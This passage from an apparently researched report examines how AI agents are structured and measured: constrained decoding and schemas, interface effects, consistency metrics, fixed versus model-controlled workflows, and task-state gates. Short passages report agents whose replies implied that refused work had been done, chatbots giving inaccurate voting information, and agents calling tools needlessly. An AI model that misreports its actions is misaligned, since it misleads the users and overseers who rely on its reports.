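The software also generates automatic tests for each stage from earlier successful runs. If a procedure later fails, the system moves it back a stage. In one case, a firmware update changed the format of a command's output, and the fixed code could no longer read it. The procedure went back to the hybrid stage so that a model could interpret the new format, and returned to fixed code after a series of successful runs. Malik's system therefore advances a procedure only after repeated successful runs, whereas an agent writes Parmar's blueprints after a single exploration.

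At launch, agents led essentially all the work. Eight months later, fixed code handled about 45% of runs, hybrid procedures 30% and agents 25%. The cost per incident fell by more than 70% while the number of incidents roughly doubled, so total spending on agents fell by around 40%.

The change in the mix could explain the whole saving. If an agent-led run uses 30,000 tokens and a hybrid run 3,000, the midpoints of their ranges, the average falls from 30,000 to 8,400, a drop of 72%. This assumes that the incidents now handled by code had used as many tokens as the others. Malik did not run a controlled comparison, and falling model prices could have had a similar effect. The results also come from one organization with many recurring faults, and an operation whose problems are mostly new would have little to convert.

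Even so, the case is a serious problem for the simplest version of the economic argument. Competition rewards lower costs, and the cheapest system for a recurring task may be one that no longer calls a model. Malik also ties freedom to act to each procedure's record instead of the model's general ability, so a better model doesn't automatically get more of it.

People did withdraw from the process, much as Gwern expects. An agent's changes need a person's approval, but fixed code runs without it because a person has already reviewed the code. Karnofsky suggested something similar in 2012, when he proposed dropping review steps that had proved reliable.

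### Why both trends can continue

Claude Code's users and Malik's team both reduced how often a person has to approve an action, so autonomy rose in both cases. Agency increases when a programmer allows every Python command, because the agent can then take a much wider range of actions, but it decreases when a procedure becomes fixed code, which can do only what the code specifies. The evidence that people are requiring fewer approvals is therefore stronger than the evidence that systems everywhere are getting wider access.

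Whether a limit lasts also depends on who controls it. A programmer can usually turn off an annoying prompt, but in a company that decision belongs to a manager who has to answer for any losses. Apart from the programming tools, the AI Agent Index found high autonomy mainly in browser agents and, after deployment, in business agents, so companies are willing to let software run unattended. Pan and colleagues' interviews suggest that companies often manage this by restricting the software, for example by giving it read-only access.

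None of these studies followed the same businesses through a change of model. If the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed limited their agents mainly because the models of 2025 were unreliable, they should have begun allowing longer runs and more open-ended planning with the models of 2026. If their main reasons were that mistakes take months to appear and that someone must be accountable for them, better models would make less difference. Pan and colleagues are now pursuing direct audits of deployed systems. Repeated audits of the same systems could distinguish between these explanations.

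## What a typed schema guarantees, and how it changes behaviour

Any limit that works by inspecting a model's output requires output that code can read. To enforce a $50 ceiling on refunds, a shop's program must find the amount in the output, and a schema specifies where it is. Nearly every arrangement in the four views therefore uses schemas somewhere, whether code, a person or a second model makes the final decision. But a schema guarantees less than people often assume, and enforcing one can change what the model decides.

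Rejecting a finished output that doesn't fit the schema means trying again, but it doesn't restrict what the model can write. Constrained decoding does, because it enforces the schema while the model is writing.

### How constrained decoding works

A language model writes one token at a time. Before each token, it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software then either picks one at random according to those probabilities or always takes the most probable one, which is called greedy decoding.

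Constrained decoding adds a step before the pick. The software works out which tokens could still lead to an output that fits the schema. It sets the probability of every other token to zero and scales up the rest so that they add up to 1. Let p(s) be the model's probability for the token s, and let A be the set of allowed tokens. The new probability is

p_C(s) = p(s) / Z if s is in A, and 0 otherwise,

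where Z is the total probability that the model gave to the allowed tokens.

Suppose the refund assistant has read a complaint and is about to write its decision. It gives "approve" a probability of 0.5, "deny" 0.3 and "ask a person" 0.2. The decision field in the shop's schema accepts only "approve" or "deny", so Z is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. Dividing by Z raises the probability of approval to 0.625 and of denial to 0.375.

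Because the schema doesn't allow "ask a person" as an answer, the assistant now decides the cases it would have passed to a clerk. In 100 such cases there are about 20 of these, and it approves about 12 or 13 of them and denies the rest. The shop's records show 100 valid decisions, with nothing to mark the doubtful ones. Adding "ask a person" to the permitted values solves the problem, but the developer has to anticipate the need for it. If a complaint doesn't mention an order number and the schema requires one, the model still has to fill in the field. A developer who can see the probabilities could also record Z and send a case to a clerk when Z is low, because a low value means the model gave much of its probability to outputs the schema forbids.

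The software rescales probabilities one token at a time, which can distort the result when two answers start with the same token. Suppose the model would write "refer to a clerk" with probability 0.4, "deny" with 0.4 and "refund" with 0.2, and that "refer" and "refund" both begin with the token "re". The schema allows only "refund" and "deny". At the first token, "re" has a probability of 0.6 and is allowed because it could become "refund". Once the model has written "re", it can only finish with "refund". The shop therefore gives a refund 60% of the time, although the model originally gave "deny" twice the probability of "refund". Labels that start with different tokens avoid this problem.

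Even when a schema is enforced at every token, the output can be invalid, because a length limit can cut it off before the closing bracket. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, enforced a format on nine models solving school mathematics problems. Most produced readable output at least 99% of the time, but one small model did so only 88.4% of the time.

### Whether a required format makes a model reason worse

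Most schemas describe JSON, a text format made of named fields and values. In 2024, Tam and colleagues reported in *Let Me Speak Freely?* that models reasoned worse when they had to answer in formats like this. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) puts those losses at 10% to 30% and gives a likely reason. A model often works out a problem by writing down the steps, and a strict format may force it to fill in the answer field first. If the shop's schema asks for a decision before an explanation, the model can't use the explanation to reach the decision.

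Researchers have since disagreed about what causes the loss of accuracy. A developer who switches to JSON usually both asks for it in the prompt and blocks any token that would break the format. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) separated the effects of these two changes across ten models and four formats, and found that most of the loss came from the request in the prompt. Letting the model reason freely before formatting its answer recovered most of the lost accuracy.

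Nguyen and colleagues went further and proved that, under certain conditions, blocking tokens cannot make a correct answer less likely. Let Y be the correct answer, and let P(Y) be the probability that the model writes it without enforcement. Enforcement divides the probability of each token in Y by the value of Z at that step. For an answer of T tokens,

P_C(Y) = P(Y) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T).

No Z is greater than 1, so P_C(Y) is at least as large as P(Y). It is larger if the software blocks any token that the model might have written on the way to Y. In the shop's case, if denial is the right decision, enforcement raises its probability from 0.3 to 0.375. Under greedy decoding, enforcement preserves any correct answer the model would have written without it, because each token in that answer was already the most probable one and blocking other tokens doesn't change that.

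The proof assumes that the schema allows the correct answer. If the right decision is to ask a person and the schema doesn't allow it, enforcement lowers the probability of that decision from 0.2 to zero. The proof also assumes that the prompt and the model's reasoning stay the same, so it covers a schema that applies only to the final answer. Nguyen and colleagues accept that constraints on the reasoning itself can help or hurt.

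The scoring matters too, because an answer in the wrong format counts as wrong. Nguyen and colleagues failed any output that wrapped correct JSON in the symbols programmers use to set off code, which they concede may seem harsh. Enforcing the schema raised Llama3-8B's score on the school mathematics problems from 42.1% to 71.8%. But without enforcement, the software could read only 58.7% of the outputs. About 72% of the readable answers were correct with or without enforcement, so the improvement came from readability. A shop whose software already removes stray symbols would gain much less.

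Across eleven open models, enforcing the output format matched or beat the same prompt without enforcement, but the choice of format still made a large difference. When asked to join the last letters of four names, Qwen3-1.7B got 9.8% right if it had to reason inside a JSON field and 65.2% if it reasoned in ordinary text before a JSON answer, with enforcement in both cases. The larger Qwen3-8B did slightly better inside JSON. A developer who moves an assistant from free text to JSON changes the prompt as well as the decoding, so the assistant may become less accurate even though the proof is correct.

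### Evidence against the decoder

In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) reached the opposite conclusion from Lee and colleagues. Verma gave three models 200 school mathematics problems, with five repeats, and measured accuracy with no format specified, with JSON requested in the prompt, and with JSON enforced.

| Model | No format | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9% | 95.1% | 93.9% |
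| gpt-oss-20b | 73.8% | 79.5% | 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9% | 80.5% | 55.2% |

Two of the three models did better when the prompt asked for JSON. All three then did worse when the decoder enforced the format, and Llama-3.1-8B lost 25.3 percentage points. Verma concludes that the decoder causes most of the loss and that the size of the loss depends on the model.

This seems to contradict Nguyen and colleagues' result for Llama3-8B, a closely related model tested on the same kind of problem. The scoring may explain part of the difference. Llama-3.1-8B scored 80.5% when asked for JSON, which suggests that Verma's scorer could read most of its output. If so, enforcement had few format errors to correct, and any harm it did would show up clearly. Enforcement could do harm by changing the model's reasoning, which the proof holds constant. A model that must begin with an opening bracket can't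 first work through the problem in ordinary text.

These measurements are easy to get wrong. In Verma's first run, Qwen3-8B scored 27.2% without a format, although it normally scores about 92% on these problems. Verma had left the model's extended reasoning on, and the length limit cut off most responses before they reached an answer. If Verma hadn't noticed, the low score might have been mistaken for a large effect of format.

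With up-to-date software, enforcement made two of the models only 1.05 to 1.27 times slower, whereas Verma had expected it to at least halve their speed.

### Small models and the 180-minute meeting

*The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) tested models small enough to run on a phone or laptop. Across three models and five kinds of puzzle, enforcing a schema raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5% to 100%, while the share of correct answers fell from 19.7% to 11.0%. Many of the correct answers given without enforcement were in a form that software couldn't use, so usable correct answers fell only from 12.0% to 11.0%. But errors became harder to notice, because nearly all of them were now valid objects with wrong content, whereas many failures without enforcement were broken outputs that a program would reject.

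Ray's clearest case is a calendar assistant built on Qwen2.5-1.5B. In 200 requests, every output fitted the schema with or without enforcement. The model booked the right meeting 91.5% of the time when the prompt alone asked for the format, but 48.0% of the time when the schema was enforced. All 104 failures under enforcement included a wrong duration. For example, when one user asked for a 30-minute meeting with Leo, the model wrote a valid request with the right date, time, person and topic but a length of 180 minutes.

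Nguyen and colleagues' proof makes this drop puzzling. The outputs already fitted the schema without enforcement, so software that blocked only invalid tokens would have had almost nothing to block. Something else probably differed between the two conditions. The decoding software may have applied narrower rules than the schema. A validator accepts fields in any order and with any spacing, but decoding software often fixes both, and a small model may handle one arrangement much worse than another. Ray also found that one model's accuracy changed when the same schema ran on a different decoding program, which suggests that the software matters.

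Enforcing a schema doesn't always hurt small models. SmolLM2, with 1.7 billion parameters, gave more correct answers with the schema enforced, because it did so badly when the prompt merely asked for JSON. In a smaller test of four models, Ray let each one solve the problem first and then put its answer into the required format. This produced the right answer 40.7% of the time, compared with 26.8% when the schema allowed only an answer.

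The loss seems much smaller in larger models. Lee and colleagues found little of it in recent models whose developers keep the weights private. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) reports that JSON does not harm strong models when they have enough spare capacity, and cites a causal analysis that found no effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios. JSON itself is probably a small risk for a shop that uses a leading model through an API. A shop that runs a small model on its own tablets should test the same requests with and without schema enforcement, and count how many refunds are correct as well as how many fit the schema.

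### Schemas that rule out wrong answers

A schema can also specify known facts about the answer, such as its length. When the task is to join the last letters of four names, the answer always has four letters. Given the names Selina, Tasha, Jarrod and Maddy, one model correctly listed the last letters as a, a, d and y, but then wrote "aaday". When Nguyen and colleagues restricted the answer to four letters, it wrote "aady". This restriction raised Llama3-8B's accuracy from 53.6% to 71.0%, while enforcing the JSON format alone had made no difference.

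A shop can fill the order field's list of permitted values with the customer's actual orders, so that the assistant can't invent an order number. The assistant can still pick the wrong order. If the customer is writing about a purchase from another account, every order on the list is wrong, and the schema forces the assistant to pick one anyway.

The prompt and the schema should also use the same words. Nguyen and colleagues asked four models to label film reviews "Positive" or "Negative", then blocked both words and allowed only alternatives such as "Good" and "Disappointing". Accuracy fell by about 6 to 9 points, for example from 94.6% to 85.8% for Qwen3.5-4B. A shop could make this mistake by writing "send it to a clerk" in the prompt when the schema has only an internal code for that action.

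### Valid outputs with wrong content

An output is valid if it fits its schema, and correct if its content is right. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) measured both for 21 models. Each model received a source text, a question and a schema, and had to fill in the schema's fields from the source. One question was whether two film directors had the same nationality. Its schema required each director's name and nationality, a true-or-false answer and the reasoning.

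The benchmark has 5,000 records based on encyclopedia passages, 209 based on scanned documents and 115 based on recorded meetings. All the models received text versions of the scans and recordings, so the scores don't depend on how well a model processes images or audio. The main measure, value accuracy, is the share of individual values that exactly match the right answer.

| Source | Best model | Outputs that fit the schema | Value accuracy |
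|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia text | GLM-4.7 | 97.2% | 83.0% |
| Scanned documents | Gemma-4-31B | 99.5% | 67.2% |
| Meetings | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 86.0% | 23.7% |

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 shows the difference most clearly. On the encyclopedia passages, 99.97% of its outputs fitted the schema, but only 48.6% were correct in every field. In one meeting, the participants set their product's target age at 15 to 35, but a model recorded "25 to 35". No schema check would catch this error, because both are plausible age ranges in the right format.

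Enforcing the schema did little to improve correctness. When Singh and colleagues tested it with three models on the meetings, value accuracy changed by between −0.7 and +3.3 percentage points. GPT-5.4's share of valid outputs fell from 86.9% to 80.8%.

The scoring is strict enough to mark "United States" wrong when the expected answer is "American", and to mark a correct list wrong when its order differs. With partial credit for overlapping words, the best score on the meetings rises from 23.7% to 46.4%, which is still poor. Singh and colleagues turned off extended reasoning wherever they could, and stronger models have come out since, so the percentages probably understate what a current model can do with extended reasoning, particularly on long meetings. The researchers' company has a model in the ranking, but it came sixth, and the gap between validity and correctness appears for every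 model.

Tool calls have the same gap. Verma tested models on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a standard set of requests with known correct calls. It also includes requests for which no available tool is suitable, so the model should not call one.

| Model | Valid calls, without and with the schema enforced | Correct calls, without and with | Declined when no tool was suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
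| Qwen3-8B | 84.5%, 100% | 52.0%, 57.5% | 91.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100%, 100% | 55.5%, 55.5% | 79.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 100%, 100% | 54.5%, 54.5% | 46.0% |

Two of the models already wrote valid calls every time, and enforcement did not make more of their calls correct. Qwen3-8B improved a little, probably because some of its calls had been right but badly formatted. The last column matters more for a shop. Llama and Mistral chose the right call about equally often, but Mistral called a tool in more than half the cases where it should have done nothing. An assistant that had a refund tool and made the same mistake would propose refunds to customers who had only asked about opening hours.

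Verma left out a fourth model because the scoring software couldn't read the format of its tool calls. The software counted the unreadable calls as decisions not to call a tool, so the model scored 97.5% for declining and would have looked like the most cautious of the four.

*Schema-Validated LLM Workflows* (Shapiro, Al-Khatib and colleagues, 2026) tested the older GPT-4o-mini on ordinary business tasks, running it 5,400 times through six software setups. Automatic checks flagged possible errors in 642 of 1,194 valid outputs that extracted details from invoices and complaints, and in 370 of 609 valid answers to questions about company policy, but in only 9 of 737 valid report summaries. The checks flagged any output that scored below 99%, and nobody confirmed the errors by hand, so some flagged outputs may be acceptable.

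Shapiro and colleagues also compared six setups that used the same model and schemas. Three produced valid output at least 99.8% of the time, and the other three less than 40% of the time. The low figures may reflect a fault in the run. Each task was repeated three times, and several of the weak setups succeeded on almost exactly a third of their repeats, as if one repeat had worked and two had failed completely. One of these setups, which called OpenAI's software directly, produced valid output every time in a smaller follow-up. The comparison is poor evidence about which library to choose, but it shows that a developer should measure validity in the finished program instead of trusting a library's description.

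Business rules like the shop's can catch some of the errors a schema misses, and code can check that a quotation appears in the source document. When two values are both plausible and permitted, somebody has to check the source. In the Bounded Autonomy trial, the changes to the wrong client's records passed every check the server made.

### The same actions through MCP and the command line

Two interfaces can offer the same actions in different forms. Bechard and colleagues' terminal agents did much better than their tool-using agents, but mostly because the terminal let agents do more. *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors* (Shi, Pang and Li, 2026) removed that difference in what agents could do.

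The study generated an MCP interface and a command-line interface from a single list of actions for each test environment. Software translated the model's response in either format into the same internal action, which the same code then checked and carried out. The model, task, information provided and step limit were also the same.

Shi and colleagues tested six models in three simulated environments. In the first, the agent moves around a house and handles objects. In the second, it shops for a product that matches a description, and in the third it carries out school science experiments. The table gives each model's score with the command line and then with MCP.

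| Model | Household | Shopping | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 44.8, 41.8 | 58.3, 64.1 | 41.0, 37.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.8, 35.1 | 59.5, 56.8 | 46.9, 53.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.7, 20.1 | 59.5, 64.4 | 39.5, 35.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 73.9, 78.4 | 61.6, 65.7 | 61.3, 60.7 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 99.3, 95.5 | 83.0, 83.5 | 77.5, 75.3 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 56.7, 67.2 | 84.5, 83.3 | 51.2, 54.0 |

Qwen3-14B scored 20.1 with MCP and 56.7 with the command line on household tasks, but 64.4 with MCP and 59.5 with the command line on shopping tasks. Neither interface was better overall, with the command line ahead in ten of the 18 comparisons and MCP in eight. Qwen3-14B's household gap was also far from typical, since half of the comparisons differed by less than four points. With an average of about 110 pairs of runs per comparison, differences that small could easily be chance.

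The interface had a more consistent effect on what the agents did. Shi and colleagues compared 2,004 pairs of runs that began in the same situation, one through each interface. In 1,889 pairs (94.3%), the agents chose different actions, failed in different ways or got different results. The first difference usually appeared near the start of the run. Many differences would be harmless, such as searching the kitchen before the bedroom. Chance also plays a part, because an agent that samples its actions may behave differently when it repeats a task through the same interface.

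To find out where the differences came from, Shi and colleagues stopped agents at particular moments and changed one part of the interface at a time: how it listed the available actions, how the model had to write its choice, or how it reported errors. The required action format often mattered most. For Qwen3-32B in the household environment, changing the format shifted the rate of failures in writing the action by 84.4 percentage points, but its final scores there differed by less than five points. An agent can try again after an error, so a large difference at one step may have little effect on the result, although the extra attempts take time and cost money.

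The interface also influenced which actions agents took. While shopping, Qwen3-14B clicked more and searched less with MCP, a shift of about six percentage points. After an error, Qwen3-4B's next attempt was acceptable 77% of the time with MCP and 50% with the command line.

Shi and colleagues then tried separating the decision from its wording. The model first chose an action in a neutral form, and the software checked and locked that choice. The model then wrote the action in the form the interface required, and could correct mistakes in the wording but not switch to a different action. With Gemini-2.5-Flash, this raised scores in all six combinations of environment and interface, by 0.8 to 9.0 points. Ray's small models also did better when they solved the problem before putting the answer into a schema.

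The six models are not among the strongest available in late 2026. DeepSeek-v4-Flash, which came first or second in every environment, had scores that never differed by more than 3.8 points between the interfaces. That fits Hou, Dumitru and colleagues' finding that the form mattered little for the newest models they tested. The effect on success may therefore be shrinking as models improve. Agents with similar scores could still behave differently, since two that complete the same number of refunds may make different mistakes.

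Shi and colleagues' two interfaces gave a model the same agency, but it behaved differently in each. A shop that has tested its refund assistant with MCP tools should test it again before moving it to a command line, even if the permissions stay the same.

### Consumer chatbots and developer access

A public chatbot usually comes with the company's own instructions, search tools and safeguards, some of which may be missing when the same model is used through the API. Researchers often use the API because it lets them send thousands of questions automatically, so they may be testing something slightly different from what the public uses.

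Before the 2026 US midterm elections, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good put voters' questions to seven AI services. According to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), 13.9% of October's answers about how to vote were inaccurate or out of date, as were about one in three of Claude's. In one example NPR saw, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones.

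Anthropic replied that the researchers had done part of the work through its API, so some of Claude's key safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit said it had separately compared Claude's API and website in an internal test and found the results comparable, which makes the API an unlikely explanation for most of the errors. But similar overall results could hide differences on particular questions, such as those about deadlines. The most convincing test would be to send the same questions to both on the same day and publish the pairs of answers.

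Meta had made a similar objection in 2024, when election officials and other experts tested five models through developer interfaces and rated half of the answers inaccurate. Meta's Llama 2 had claimed that Californians could vote by text message. Meta replied that Llama 2 was for developers, and that when it put the same prompts to Meta AI, its product for the public, most of the answers directed users to official sources (CBS News, *AI chatbots are serving up wildly inaccurate election information, new study says*). The testers acknowledged that developer interfaces don't always give the same answers as the chatbots (Los Angeles Times, *AI doesn’t have all the answers*, 2024).

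They also pointed out that the public could reach Llama 2 anyway, through chatbots on Perplexity Labs and Poe, where the safeguards in Meta's own app did not apply. For the same reason, a test through the API can be more relevant to a campaign or county office that wants to build its own voting assistant.

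## Whether fixed steps make results more predictable

In Shi and colleagues' tests, agents that started from the same situation almost always acted differently at some step. A shop that sets the order of steps in code wants less of this variation, so that two customers with the same complaint get the same treatment. Its success depends on whether it is trying to predict the assistant's actions, the result for the customer, or how bad the worst cases are.

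### Actions, results and worst cases

An auditor cares about actions, such as whether the assistant always checks the order before it pays. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) compared the tools that agents used when they repeated a task. The similarity of two runs is 1 − d/m, where d is the number of additions, removals and replacements needed to turn one sequence of tools into the other, and m is the length of the longer sequence. If one run fetches the order, checks the policy and pays, and another skips the policy check, their similarity is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67.

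Over 1,140 runs of 19 office tasks, with models from 2024 and 2025, the average similarity between agents' tool sequences was 0.87. The inputs that agents gave to the tools varied more, averaging 0.69 on a comparable scale. Agents got 90.2% of runs right where their sequences were steadiest and 61.2% where they were not. Differences in inputs did not predict failure, and Yagubyan considers them mostly harmless, such as searching for "alice" instead of "Alice". But the amount of a refund is also an input, and changing it from 35 dollars to 350 would matter. The link between steady sequences and success doesn't prove that forcing a sequence would prevent failures, because a vague request can cause both an erratic sequence and a wrong answer.

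In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran each task five times and gave it a consistency score of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. They used greedy decoding where a model allowed it, but results still varied because servers round numbers slightly differently depending on how many requests they are handling.

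Across the 15 models, released over the 24 months to mid-2026, reliability improved much less than accuracy. Reliability improved more on simulated customer service than on open-ended research questions. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that structured tasks may make consistent behaviour easier, though they can't rule out that other differences between the two sets of tasks explain the gap.

An agent can be consistently wrong. For example, an assistant that refused every valid refund would get a perfect consistency score. On one type of decision in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage analytical work, 11 of 13 agents failed to get a single task right on all three attempts, and the failures recurred when the agents tried again.

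An average can also hide rare but serious errors. A workflow that usually pays the right refund but occasionally pays ten times too much may be worse for the shop than one that makes smaller mistakes more often. To show how bad the worst results are, researchers can report the average score in the worst tenth of runs.

### The chance that every run succeeds

The usual measure of repeated success is pass^k, the chance that an agent completes a task in all of k runs. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced it with τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations. GPT-4o completed about 61% of the retail tasks in a single attempt, but only about a quarter in all of eight attempts. Pass^k falls as k grows, unlike pass@k, which is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds.

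If each run succeeds with probability p and the runs are independent, pass^k, the probability that all k runs succeed, is p^k. A refund assistant that handles a complaint correctly 90% of the time would do so ten times in a row with probability 0.9^10, or about 35%. To estimate pass^k from n runs of which c succeeded, researchers calculate the share of groups of k runs that contain only successes, C(c, k) / C(n, k). With nine successes in ten runs, pass^2 is estimated at 36/45, or 80%.

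The 35% figure assumes that every complaint is equally difficult. Suppose instead that the assistant always handles the same 90 complaints out of 100 correctly and always gets the other ten wrong. Its average is still 90%, but pass^10 rises from 35% to 90%. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves that, in general, hidden differences between tasks raise the rate of repeated success above what the simple formula predicts.

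Recent results fall between these extremes. In *E-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on changes to product data, Kimi-K3 averaged 73.8% per attempt. If all the tasks had been equally hard, it would have completed about 40% of them in all three attempts, but it completed 58.8% in all three and 87.6% in at least one. GPT-5.5's figures were 57.6% and 83.0%. The results were more extreme in *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026), where Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 65 of 100 tasks in all three runs, failed 28 in all three, and had mixed results on only seven.

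This distinction matters for fixed steps because the two patterns need different remedies. If the same ten complaints always fail, the shop can find them and send them to a clerk, but repeating a run won't help. If any complaint might fail, the shop can't learn much about which will fail next time from testing each one once. Three runs are often too few to distinguish the two patterns, since an assistant with an 80% chance of success on each run passes three times in a row about half the time.

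### Who controls the steps in a COBOL translation

Lwin and Kumar (2026) tested the effect of a fixed order of steps in *Deterministic vs. LLM-Controlled Orchestration for COBOL-to-Python Modernization*. COBOL is an old programming language that many banks and governments still depend on. They had three models translate programs from a standard COBOL test suite into Python. They kept the prompts, tools and settings the same and changed only whether fixed code or the model controlled the order of steps.

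In the fixed workflow, the model wrote the code, and software applied, validated and tested it in the same order every time, with a limited number of retries. Under model control, the model chose which tool to use next, how to repair a failure and when to stop.

In the table, accuracy is the average share of tests on which a translation produced the same output as the original program. A run succeeds only if the translation passes every test. Each cell gives the result for the fixed order first, then the result for model control.

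| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy in the worst tenth of runs | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.6%, 96.4% | 95.3%, 94.9% | 90.2%, 91.8% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 96.9%, 96.4% | 95.6%, 95.1% | 91.0%, 93.7% |
| Grok-Code-Fast-1 | 96.1%, 95.8% | 94.3%, 93.4% | 87.2%, 90.6% |

The fixed order improved accuracy by at most half a percentage point and improved the worst runs by less than one point. Lwin and Kumar give no margins of error, so some of these differences may be chance. The worst runs were also close to the average under both arrangements, with a gap of 1.3 points in each case for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, so there was little unpredictability for a fixed order to remove.

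Model control produced more fully successful runs than the fixed order with all three models, by 1.6 to 3.4 percentage points. Its accuracy was still slightly lower, which would make sense if its failures were worse. If each successful run is counted as 100% accurate, the remaining runs with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max averaged about 66% accuracy under the fixed order and 43% under model control. A model that can keep trying different repairs may fix more translations but also do more damage to the ones it can't fix.

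The paper's counts of individual tests also slightly favour the fixed order, but they contain an error. The paper lists 201 failures under the fixed order in one part of the test suite, but only 154 in total.

Cost differed far more. Model control used up to 3.5 times as many tokens as the fixed order. For programs that read and write files in sequence, a successful translation cost about 40 dollars under the fixed order and over 140 dollars under model control. A bank with thousands of programs to translate would have good reason to fix the order even if it made no difference to quality.

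The experiment suits a fixed order because the stages are known in advance and tests can check the result. Lwin and Kumar, like Anthropic, expect open-ended work to go better when the model controls the order.

### Task state shown, stated or enforced

Many jobs have fixed rules but no fixed order, because the person giving the instructions changes their mind. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) studies an agent managing a purchasing project in which some steps must come before others and each should happen only once. Over 44 turns, the user asks for steps out of order, cancels one, and mentions finished work in a way that sounds like a new request. The user also asks for steps that aren't ready and once explicitly orders the agent to redo something.

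The agent has to keep track of the task state, meaning which steps are done, cancelled, waiting for another step or ready. Zhang, Kweon and Han gave it this information in four ways:

- With the transcript alone, the agent had only the original brief and the conversation.
- With a checklist, every message from the user came with an accurate list of each step's status.
- With directives, software worked out which step the user meant and told the agent what to do, for example that the step was already done.
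- With enforcement, the agent received the same directives, and a gate refused to record any step that was done, cancelled or not ready.

An episode counted as a success only if the agent carried out each due step exactly once and did nothing else. The table shows the success rates for ten-step projects, with 128 episodes in each cell.

| | Qwen3.6-35B | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-235B, reasoning before each reply |
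|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 25% | 38% | 80% |
| Checklist | 32% | 55% | 80% |
| Directives | 68% | 84% | 88% |
| Enforcement | 98% | 98% | 95% |

The checklist helped less than one might expect. In one episode, the agent had already obtained an insurance certificate when the user mentioned the insurance again, with a new work order number. The agent noted that the step was marked as done on the checklist, then repeated it. Agents without per-turn reasoning did better when they kept their own list (70%) than when they read an accurate one (55%), even though their lists sometimes contained mistakes.

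Success under enforcement varies little between models because the gate makes most of the difficult decisions. Zhang and colleagues calculated that an agent with no memory that did whatever the user asked would succeed every time if the gate had a perfect record of the task, and 99% of the time with the record the software actually built from the brief. Success therefore depends mainly on whether the record is correct. When they introduced errors into it, success fell from 98% to 72% with fewer than one error per episode, and to 6% with six or seven.

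Most of the remaining failures were omissions, and Schneider showed that a gate that can only refuse actions cannot prevent omissions. In about half of them, the gate wrongly classified a step as not ready. Refusals could also mislead the user. In 70 of 86 cases with the smaller model, the agent's reply implied that the refused work had gone ahead. Telling the agent about the refusal in the same turn eliminated these false reports.

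The increase from 84% to 98% is less certain than the rest. The scoring counted any reply containing a reference code as an attempt at the step, even if the agent was quoting an old code while declining to repeat the work. When Zhang and colleagues excluded those replies, the difference between directives and enforcement was no longer statistically clear for Qwen3-235B. A stronger model may not need a gate for this job. With only the transcript, and reasoning before each reply, DeepSeek V4 Pro succeeded in 32 of 32 episodes when the brief said that each step should happen once, and in 16 when that sentence was removed.

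The gate also relied on a model to work out which step each request referred to. The model was almost always right when requests used standard wording, and right about 97.6% of the time after another model rephrased them. Over 44 turns, the lower rate means about one mistake per episode. The extra structure helped the agent follow the rules but also made it more vulnerable to such mistakes. With rephrased requests, success fell from 100% to 78% under enforcement and from 92% to 58% under directives, while agents with only the transcript or checklist did no worse than before.

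How much a gate helps depends on the kind of failure, as two outside tests show. The first used the airline part of τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. A gate that enforced the airline's policy raised Qwen3-235B's success rate from 39% to 54%, because that model often tried to make bookings or changes that the policy forbade. But showing the model the relevant records without enforcing anything raised the rate to 52%, so the gate itself may have added little. The gate made no difference for the smaller Qwen3.6-35B, which rarely attempted forbidden changes.

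In PM-Bench, an agent has to recognise from ordinary text when it is time to act. For example, a shop might ask its assistant to offer a replacement when a customer seems attached to a broken lamp. No record shows when that moment has come, so the gate had to rely on a model's judgement. Qwen3.6-35B scored 63% with the transcript and 72% with a checklist, but only 55% when the gate enforced the judgement. The gate refused about 22 of the model's choices per run, 17 of which were correct.

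### Turning a written procedure into a workflow

Most companies already have written procedures, and giving one to an agent as text is much easier than programming a workflow. Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Natural-Language Workflows Are Not Software Yet*, built a system called ARTIC that does the programming automatically. A model divides the procedure into steps and lists the information each step needs and produces. Ordinary code then runs the steps and chooses between branches.

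In one example, a patient qualifies for complex care if they have a high risk score or a recent medical emergency. An agent reading the whole procedure may misread "or" as "and", or follow the referring doctor's suggestion instead of the rule. ARTIC's workflow gives the relevant step only the risk score and the record of recent care, so the doctor's suggestion can't affect that step. The workflow's structure also encodes the "or".

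Xu and colleagues tested this on 488 cases from 11 procedures, using three fairly cheap models. The average success rate rose from 62% to 85% for one model, from 46% to 82% for another and from 60% to 85% for the third. They then ran 25 medical cases ten times each. With the compiled workflow, about 72% of cases were correct in all ten runs, compared with 16% when the agent read the text.

The workflow got about 88% of single runs right. If every case had the same 88% chance, only about 28% of cases would have been correct in all ten runs, so most of the failures must have come from the same few cases. A hospital could identify those cases and have a person handle them. The sample is small, though, so each case accounts for four percentage points.

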